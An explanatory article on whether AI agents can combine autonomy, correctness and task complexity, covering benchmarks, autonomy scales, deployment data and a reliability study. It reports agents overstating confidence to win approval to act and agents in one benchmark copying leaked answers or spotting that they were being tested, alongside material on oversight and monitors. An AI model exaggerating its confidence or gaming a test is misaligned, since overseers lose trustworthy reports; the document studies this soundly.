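# Autonomy, correctness and task complexity in AI agents: whether all three can be had together

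## What an AI agent is, and the claim that it can have only two of three properties

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until it stops. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, decide whether the policy covers it and send the money. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and companies use them to deal with customers.

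Vendors often sell agents as systems that do complex work correctly without supervision, a description that combines autonomy, correctness and task complexity. Autonomy is how much an agent does, and with what consequences, before a person checks or approves its actions. Correctness is how often and how dependably the agent gets a task right. Task complexity is how hard the task is, judged by how many steps depend on one another, how long a skilled person would need and how vague the goal is. The two-of-three claim, held by some researchers and vendors, is that current agents can combine any two of these properties but not all three.

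### The agent loop

When a customer tells a shop's AI support agent that a kettle arrived broken, the software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and the customer's message. The model responds with text, which is either a message to the customer or a request to call a tool, such as one that fetches the order. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Now that the prompt includes the order's price and date, the model may request the refund policy, then the refund itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle as the heart of every agent, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example.

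The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool request. The message may be a question to the user or a statement that the work is complete. The basic loop doesn't check whether that statement is true, so a developer who wants a check has to add one.

The damage an agent can do depends on its tools. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. An agent that can only look things up will at worst give somebody a wrong answer. If a shop's agent can also issue refunds, its mistakes can cost the shop money directly.

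In Codex, Bolin explains, the scaffold also condenses the conversation history when it grows too long, because a single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. It gives the model instructions on which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user before running a command. A developer can therefore raise or lower an agent's autonomy by editing the scaffold, without changing the model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that scaffold design substantially affects how well coding agents handle long jobs.

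### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and the logic that marks it a grader. A grader can examine both the transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and which tools it called, and the outcome, which is the state of things after the attempt. The two may not match. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation.

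Anthropic's sample task for a refund agent uses both kinds of evidence. The grader checks that the support ticket is closed and the refund has gone through. It also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid out no more than $100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns. A second language model grades softer qualities, such as whether the agent explained the decision clearly.

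Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of this type, τ-bench, at the company Sierra. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of tools and a written company policy to follow. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent's score on such a benchmark is usually the share of trials it passes, and it depends on both the model and the scaffold.

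Scores can mislead because the people who write the tasks and answer keys make mistakes. Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 tasks in the original airline part of τ-bench. In the successor benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the customer than the expected one.

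A more basic limit is that a typical test of this kind doesn't show how much better the same agent would do if somebody approved its refunds. The benchmark's designers fix the complexity by choosing the tasks, and fix the autonomy by letting the agent run with no employee to approve or correct anything. They then measure correctness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the related argument that if autonomy is a design decision that developers can take independently of capability, evaluators should measure the two separately.

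### Narayanan's version of the claim

Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that, for the time being, an agent can have "only two out of these three properties": it is general-purpose, it works in high-stakes settings, and it is automated. General-purpose means that a user can instruct the agent to do different tasks, whereas traditional software serves one purpose. Narayanan, who leads a group at Princeton University that works on evaluating agents, made the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on July 9.

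Examples of each pair are easy to find. Software that clears bank payments is automated and high-stakes, but it does only one thing. A coding agent is general-purpose and may work on very important software, but an engineer reviews its changes before release. Research tools that search the web and write a report are general and largely automated, but a bad report usually does little harm. Narayanan had already used the consequences of errors to explain such differences in a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In that conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, they discussed how a research tool generates text, while a shopping agent takes actions that are costly to get wrong.

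When a reader asked for clearer definitions, Narayanan called the claim ultimately empirical and, about a year after first posting it, had still seen no convincing example of a deployed agent with all three properties. Narayanan expected the claim to hold because general-purpose agents remain unreliable, which makes running them unsupervised on high-stakes work too risky. Overcoming this limit would take either substantial technical progress on reliability or a non-technical invention such as insurance for AI agents.

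Insurance is an odd item on that list, because it changes who bears the loss but leaves the agent as error-prone as before. The claim is therefore at least partly about what organisations can sensibly deploy. This makes the evidence for it weaker than it first looks, because firms may hold back for reasons other than unreliable agents. Narayanan lists several in the same keynote, including the work of connecting models to existing systems, professional knowledge that the models lack, and regulation that forbids some uses. Agents capable of all three properties could exist for some time before anyone was allowed to use them that way.

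It is also unclear how long the claim will hold. Cotra doubted that reliability is a separate quality that developers must improve case by case. Cotra thought models may lack one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors, and could become reliable once they have them. Narayanan thought a slow process more likely but accepted that it is not logically necessary.

### Where the two sets of properties come apart

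Narayanan's "automated" matches autonomy fairly well. The main difference is that automation sounds all-or-nothing, while autonomy comes in degrees. For example, an agent might pay refunds under $50 by itself and ask about larger ones.

The stakes of a job determine how correct an agent needs to be. An agent that is right 97 times in 100 may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but useless for paying salaries. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton study, points out that even consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time.

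The match between generality and complexity is the loosest. A program that plans routes for a delivery fleet solves a very hard problem and does nothing else. An assistant that renames files, sets reminders and converts currencies is fairly general, but all its tasks are easy. Generality and complexity often go together in practice because a general agent receives requests that nobody foresaw, many of them vague, and its developer cannot test them all in advance. But since an agent can have one without the other, evidence can refute one version of the claim without refuting the other. Suppose a company built an agent only for moving old databases to new systems, and it did long, intricate migrations unsupervised with almost no failures. That would refute the two-of-three claim about complexity but not Narayanan's version, because the agent is not general-purpose.

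An older triad is closer to the one about complexity. Joglekar (2025), in *The Agency, Control, Reliability (ACR) Tradeoff for Agents*, wrote that a successful support agent needs high agency, the ability to solve highly complex problems, and very high reliability. Joglekar works at Intercom, which sells the support agent Fin. The company ran agents repeatedly against simulated customers and counted a task as passed only if the agent succeeded every time. Agents that chose their own tool calls did far worse on complex tasks than on simple ones. Joglekar concluded that the trade-off between agency and reliability seemed "non-negotiable" for the models of the day. This is a vendor's explanation of a product decision, based on models from early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence about current agents.

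### Regularity, impossibility or price

People who repeat the two-of-three claim can mean different things by it. On the most modest reading, the agents of a given period do not show all three properties together. Narayanan's "for the time being" fits this reading, as does the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that even leading agents are unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many contexts. That report came out in February 2026, and its finding might not hold for later models even if it was accurate then.

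A much stronger reading is that the combination is impossible, however good models become. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and no number of failed agents would establish it, so it needs a proof. One alleged proof starts from computational complexity theory. Another concerns a related set of three properties. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent cannot fully combine helpfulness (choosing the best action), calibration (stating a confidence that equals its true chance of success) and autonomy (acting without asking for approval).

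Their argument is about incentives. The agent reports a confidence *r*, and in the simplest case an overseer lets it act only if *r* reaches a threshold *t*. Training penalises the agent by the square of the gap between *r* and its true chance of success *p*, and rewards it for tasks it gets to carry out. Now take a task where *p* is below *t*. An honest report brings no penalty, but the agent may not act and earns nothing. Reporting exactly *t* costs *w*<sub>C</sub>(*t* − *p*)² and earns *w*<sub>A</sub>*R*, where *R* is the reward for the task and the two *w*'s are the weights that training places on calibration and autonomy. The agent therefore gains by exaggerating whenever

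*w*<sub>A</sub>*R* > *w*<sub>C</sub>(*t* − *p*)².

With a threshold of 0.9, a true chance of 0.7 and equal weights, the penalty is 0.04. Exaggerating is then worthwhile for any task valued above 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem does not establish the two-of-three claim. Calibration means accurately stating the chance of success, which an agent can do even when that chance is poor. The conflict also arises only if some tasks are harder than the agent can reliably handle, so a more capable agent meets it less often. Finally, Lovén and colleagues rule out having all three properties only at their exact maximum. Short of that, they describe a frontier along which a designer trades some of one property for more of another.

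The remaining reading is that the claim describes a trade-off. More autonomy reduces correctness somewhat, or more correctness takes more money and time, and the trade-off can become less severe from year to year. A buyer could still have a good deal of all three.

### A refund agent in three designs

The shop with the broken kettle illustrates the choice. Some of its refund requests are simple, but others are complicated. For example, a customer may have lost the login, paid partly with a gift card, and want money back for two out of five items after the deadline. The shop would like an agent to settle all of these requests correctly without staff, but suppose the best agent it can buy makes too many mistakes on the complicated ones.

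The shop could give up autonomy. The agent reads every request, investigates it and drafts a decision, and an employee approves the decision before any money moves.

It could instead give up complexity. The agent follows fixed steps: verify the customer, find the order, check that it is recent and under $100, issue the refund, and confirm. Everything else goes to staff. Intercom did something similar by having customers break tasks into explicit steps, and Joglekar reports a considerable gain in reliability on simple and moderate tasks. Joglekar calls this giving up agency, meaning the agent's freedom to choose its own route. But if no employee approves each refund, the agent has an easier task and is as autonomous as before in the sense used here.

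The shop could also let the agent settle every request alone and absorb the errors, which gives up correctness. Whether this is sensible depends on how much the errors cost compared with review. If the agent decides 4% of requests wrongly and each mistake costs $50 on average, errors cost $2 per request. Having an employee on $30 an hour spend three minutes on each request costs $1.50, so review pays for itself if the employee catches more than three quarters of the mistakes. If the error rate falls to 2%, errors cost only $1 per request, and the shop saves money by dropping the review. A jeweller whose average mistake costs $5,000 would lose $100 per request at that same 2% error rate, so running the agent unsupervised would be very unwise.

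## Autonomy: how much an agent does before anyone checks

When a shop stops reviewing its agent's refunds, the agent becomes more autonomous even though its model, tools and error rate stay the same. Autonomy has two parts: the amount of work an agent does between human checks, and the actions it may take without approval. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. For example, an agent that reads 400 order records before reporting to an employee has done a lot of work at no risk to the shop. Sending a single $5,000 refund without approval is little work, but the money has left the shop's account before anyone checks.

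### Running time, capability and generality

Running time is a common measure of an agent's autonomy, but it also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, treats running time as an imperfect proxy for this reason. Anthropic sells a fast mode of one model that produces text 2.5 times as quickly. A job that takes the ordinary version 25 minutes might take little more than 10 in fast mode, though the agent would do just as much unsupervised. Running time also differs from an agent's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they would take a human expert.

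*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is also separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while an agent that can use only a calculator has a lot if it works all day with nobody watching.

Some published scales mix autonomy with generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which a system with "restricted autonomy" does a single automated task and one with "partial autonomy" does a range of them. A spam filter would rank near the bottom of that scale, even though it discards messages without anyone approving its decisions.

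The share of code that AI writes is another poor measure of autonomy. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of new code at Google, but human developers then review it.

### A scale of autonomy levels

Engineers ranked automated systems by level long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each named after the role left to the user. The table uses that essay's example, in which a user asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. The model, the tools and the request are the same at every level.

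| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent edit a plan together and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment and request changes but cannot take over. |
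| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs a password or a sign-off, such as on the format of the report. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log and switch it off. |

The scale measures the user's involvement, not the consequences of the agent's actions, so an agent that renames photographs and one that runs the payroll are both at level 5 if the user can only watch. The "user" can also be another AI agent. Here, only a check by a person counts, and how far an automatic check can replace it remains an open question.

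The same essay proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. Otherwise a helper approves or rejects its actions, then offers advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches that rate. The result is the highest autonomy at which the agent is still correct enough, which is useful for a buyer to know. But it isn't quite what the essay set out to measure, because if autonomy is the developer's decision, the test can only show which decisions would be sensible.

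### Hard cases

If the shop's employee has to approve every refund but clicks "approve" on each one unread, the agent has as much autonomy over refunds as if the shop had removed the approval step. Approval limits the agent only if the person might refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem as approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent can therefore become more autonomous over a few weeks without anybody changing a setting.

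An agent might run for ten hours in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from everything else. It does plenty of work between checks, but its actions cannot affect anything outside as long as the sandbox holds. A single autonomy score would hide the difference between how much an agent does unchecked and how much it can affect. After the run, an engineer who reads the agent's code before it goes into a product can still catch the mistakes, but if the code goes live automatically, the sandbox has only delayed their consequences.

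A shop's agent that may refund $10 but not $1,000 on its own has no single level of autonomy. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a scale from A0 to A4 that handles this case better, because it treats autonomy separately from permission to take part in an action. At A2, an agent can carry out a consequential action only after a human approves it or an equivalent external confirmation arrives. At A3, it acts alone within a "bounded authority envelope". The shop's agent would be at A3 for the $10 refund and A2 for the $1,000 one, so it makes more sense to assess autonomy for each action. A sensible envelope would also cap the total refunded per day, because an agent limited only to $10 per refund could still wrongly pay 300 refunds overnight, losing the shop $3,000.

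An agent that stops to ask when it is unsure is the most awkward case. It does less before a person looks, and in that sense uses less autonomy than it has. But the agent still chooses when to stop, and the shop has to trust that choice. If the scaffold blocks every refund over $50 until a person approves it, the agent cannot skip the approval however confident it is, but an agent that asks only when unsure will pay a wrong refund whenever it is confidently wrong. Lovén and colleagues' result makes this more worrying, since training that rewards an agent for acting can also reward it for overstating its confidence.

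Some evidence suggests that agents ask at roughly the right times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some awareness of uncertainty but accepts that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

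### How much autonomy deployed agents get

Most agents in use in 2025 seem to have had very little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. The main results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge whether the agent's outputs were correct.

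One interviewed team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent completes each stage itself but cannot change the order. Another team's agent recommends fixes to software systems, and engineers carry them out. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows they had laid out in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox with rigorous automatic tests.

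These percentages come from a small sample, in which 68% of 60 is about 41 systems. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The 74% includes people who judge outputs during development, so it does not mean people approve three quarters of what live agents do. The responses date from July to October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

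In Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. New users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic infers that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

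If so, automatic approval overstates the agent's autonomy, because a user who watches the screen is still checking. The data record interruptions but don't show how closely these users were watching. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. But a customer might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

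People were less involved when the goal was more complex. Anthropic found human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. If users were giving up autonomy to get complex work done correctly, involvement should have been higher for the complex tasks. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds. The figures suggest that people often let agents work alone on hard tasks, whether or not the agents are good enough. They don't measure how often the complex work was correct, so they don't refute the two-of-three claim.

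AI companies have strong reasons to push autonomy furthest in their own research. But according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report for that model, describes some components of AI research as increasingly automated, "but humans remain involved".

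Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the share of AI research and development at Anthropic that AI "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An agent that leads does most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same 26% as work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". This wording makes the work sound more independent than it is, because a person still approves the result.

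Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that people at OpenAI and Anthropic review less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. This estimate isn't directly comparable with DeepMind's 88%, because the companies differ and the two figures count different things. The estimate covers activity that reaches a dedicated human safety reviewer, usually after an automatic monitor has flagged it. It leaves out steering by engineers, such as correcting an agent's code, so the same company can look closely or barely supervised depending on which kind of check is counted.

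### Does low autonomy show that agents are unreliable?

Practitioners' explanations suggest that concerns about reliability often limit how much autonomy agents get. Reliability was the main development challenge in the Berkeley-led survey, and interviewed teams said they restricted their agents to keep them reliable. Pan and colleagues identified five teams whose agents made more mistakes as tasks became more complex, a problem that often led teams to add human verification. In Claude Code, users interrupted the agent most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

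Anthropic argues that current models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It points out that the longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because Anthropic was improving the product throughout and users were trying more ambitious work. Anthropic also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But one would also expect this if unreliability had been limiting autonomy, since people step in less when the agent fails less.

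Company policy is better evidence that some of the restraint is caution. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that Google will never fully drop human oversight. A company with that policy will keep people involved however reliable its agents become. This can slow the work. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The idle time does not show whether the agent needed that input or could have continued correctly without it.

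Some teams also limit their agents because they cannot tell how reliable the agents are. Three quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark for their agent. The team with the insurance agent learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. It would be reasonable to restrict even an excellent agent when feedback is that slow.

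Counting what reviewers change would be the best way to separate these explanations. If an employee carefully reads 1,000 refund decisions and corrects 100, the agent is unreliable, whereas only two corrections would mean the shop is being cautious, perhaps rightly if the refunds are large. Companies rarely publish such counts, and without them, low autonomy is only weak evidence that agents cannot do complex work correctly alone. DeepMind's 88% is closer to what is needed because it concerns whether a human had to steer or contribute, but that human may have been fixing a mistake or just telling the agent which of two good designs the team preferred.

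## Correctness: average accuracy and dependable behaviour

Benchmarks measure how often agents are right more directly than company habits do, but the usual score is accuracy, the average share of tasks an agent completes successfully. A shop would also need to know an agent's reliability, which is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it behaves. Suppose two refund agents each settle 70% of requests correctly. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 70% and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on every request. They have the same accuracy but differ in reliability.

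### Two agents that score 70%

The difference shows up when an evaluator gives the agents each task several times. Two common measures summarise the results: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on a task, and its attempts are independent of one another, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k = *p*<sup>k</sup>.

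A benchmark score averages these values over all tasks. For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.7 on every task, so pass@5 is 1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup> = 0.998 and pass^5 is 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.168. For the steady agent, *p* is 1 on 70% of tasks and 0 on the others, so pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.70.

Outcome consistency expresses the same contrast as one number. Each task scores (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. These scores are averaged over tasks.

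| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.168 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

These two agents are the extremes. Any other agent with 70% accuracy falls between them on all three measures.

If five customers bring five different requests picked at random, the steady agent and the erratic agent each have a 17% chance of settling all five correctly. The steady agent makes as many mistakes on average, but its consistency makes them much easier to find. The shop may notice that it always mishandles orders paid partly by gift card, send those to staff and let the agent settle the rest alone. The shop would then have both autonomy and correctness on a narrower set of tasks. It can't do the same with the erratic agent, because every request carries the same 30% risk of a mistake.

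The erratic agent does better where the user can retry and there is a way to identify a correct attempt, such as a test suite for some coding tasks. A refund agent working alone cannot rely on this, so pass^k is the more relevant measure for that job.

Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-facing agents, estimates pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in four runs out of five. Of the ten possible groups of three runs, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share of groups with at least one success, which is 1 in this example because every group of three includes a success.

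### The Princeton study

Consistency is only one part of reliability. The fullest attempt to measure the rest is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan and four colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They identified four recurring concerns in how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making judge whether a system is dependable. They derived twelve metrics from these concerns, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on the study's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

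| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result when the agent repeats a task | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Trajectory, distribution | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Trajectory, sequence | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
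| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | More confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

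The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser's team reports safety separately because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Narayanan is also the best-known proponent of the two-of-three claim, so it matters how the team chose its metrics. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they fixed the list of metrics before running any experiments so that their expectations wouldn't influence it. They still call the choice partly subjective.

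The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and May 2026. The team tested each on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA questions are simple for people but take several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. The team used 165 of them, each with a short answer that a program can check. It used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, the airline tasks without known errors. Every agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where possible, but small numerical differences between runs on the providers' computers can still change an agent's output.

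The team then varied the test conditions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, they renamed data fields and changed the format of a departure time from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. In another set, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team also used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or refunding too much.

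### What the study found

Its main conclusion is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time, but all 15 agents were less consistent in the order of those actions. Costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, were generally more reliable than others, though their reliability rose less than their accuracy.

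Broken tools affected the agents' performance surprisingly little. Rewording the request reduced it more, by an amount that varied widely between models. Both findings have caveats. In the published pseudocode for the fault test, the software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) ended in an error that the agent had to handle. The rewording also did not always keep the task equally hard. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a published paraphrase of it names Paris.

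Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. But a shop that wants to review only the doubtful refunds needs discrimination, where results are much weaker. Discrimination is how often an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.54, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding which of its decisions an employee should read. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

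Newer models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. The study describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. On the tracker, however, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or lower, which means their violations are at least medium in severity on average. A few severe cases could produce that average.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how reliability is scored. The least accurate agent solved only 16.7% of tasks but has a reliability score of 0.69, because it gets credit for failing the same tasks every time and the robustness metrics compare it only with its own undisturbed performance. Even a perfect agent could score only 0.31 higher. The best agent scores 0.87, so its shortfall from a perfect score is 0.13, less than half that of the least accurate agent.

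The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate. This fits Cotra's suspicion that reliability is not wholly separate from accuracy, though some of the overlap comes from how the metrics are calculated. For example, a more accurate agent will tend to have a better Brier score even if it is no better at telling its successes from its failures.

### A corrected formula and leaked answers

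The first version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were. It scored each task by dividing the variation between runs by the most variation possible at that success rate, then subtracting the result from 1. But it used the variance formula for estimating a population from a sample, which gives a result 25% too large for five runs. Any task with mixed results therefore scored below zero, and the software raised the score to zero, so a task the agent solved four times out of five counted the same as one it solved three times. After four people independently reported the mistake, the team switched to (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the observed success rate, which gives those two tasks scores of 0.36 and 0.04.

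In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues gave outcome consistency scores of 0.30 to 0.75 for 14 models. The tracker's corrected range, for 15 models, is 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.84 could mean that an agent got the same result all five times on 80% of tasks, while its results split four to one on 10% and three to two on the other 10%.

With few runs, the new formula errs slightly in the other direction and gives scores that are too high. An agent with a true 70% chance of success on every task should score 0.16, but its expected score over five runs is 0.33, because some tasks will by luck come out as all successes. Even an agent that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.20.

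The team also found that agents could get at the answers to GAIA questions in three ways. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open. File paths contained the benchmark's name, so the agent could identify the test it was taking. Some agents also visited websites that host copies of the answers. Such leaks inflate accuracy because copied answers count as correct. The final version of the study closes all three routes.

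A software component missing from the scaffold lowered accuracy instead, by making agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. Those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent behaviour, although the model didn't cause them. The team has fixed this too.

The study covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and another scaffold could produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations, and can make mistakes. The tests ran at temperature zero, which may overstate the consistency users would get, since some agents need more randomness to reach their best accuracy.

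Twenty-six tasks is also a very small test. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese chess, shows how unreliable small samples can be. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass^3 of 5.9% on all 119 positions, but a pass^3 of zero on about half of the random sets of ten positions drawn from them. The problem should be less severe for agents that succeed more often, but a few lucky or unlucky tasks can still change the score on a small benchmark.

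### Newer agents on repeated tasks

The newest model in the Princeton study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, and as of late November the tracker had not added a later one. Other researchers have since run newer agents repeatedly on different tasks. Their results can't extend Princeton's trend, but they show whether recent agents behave more like the steady agent or the erratic one.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 507 business tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and staff support at a bank and a consultancy. A simulated user makes a request, such as changing a booking, and reveals some details only if the agent asks. The agent has to follow a written policy of up to 3,700 words. It passes only if the company's records end up exactly right, with no unwanted changes. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

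Claude Opus 5 had the highest accuracy, 66.5%, and succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of tasks. An erratic agent with the same accuracy would do so on about 0.03% of tasks, so Opus 5 is much closer to the steady agent. The tasks it never failed account for 71% of its successes.

Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an accuracy of 57.4%, only nine points lower, but it succeeded every time on just 17.6% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 10.9% every time, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either number. Some of the variation may come from the simulated user, which can phrase its replies differently from run to run, but real customers do that too.

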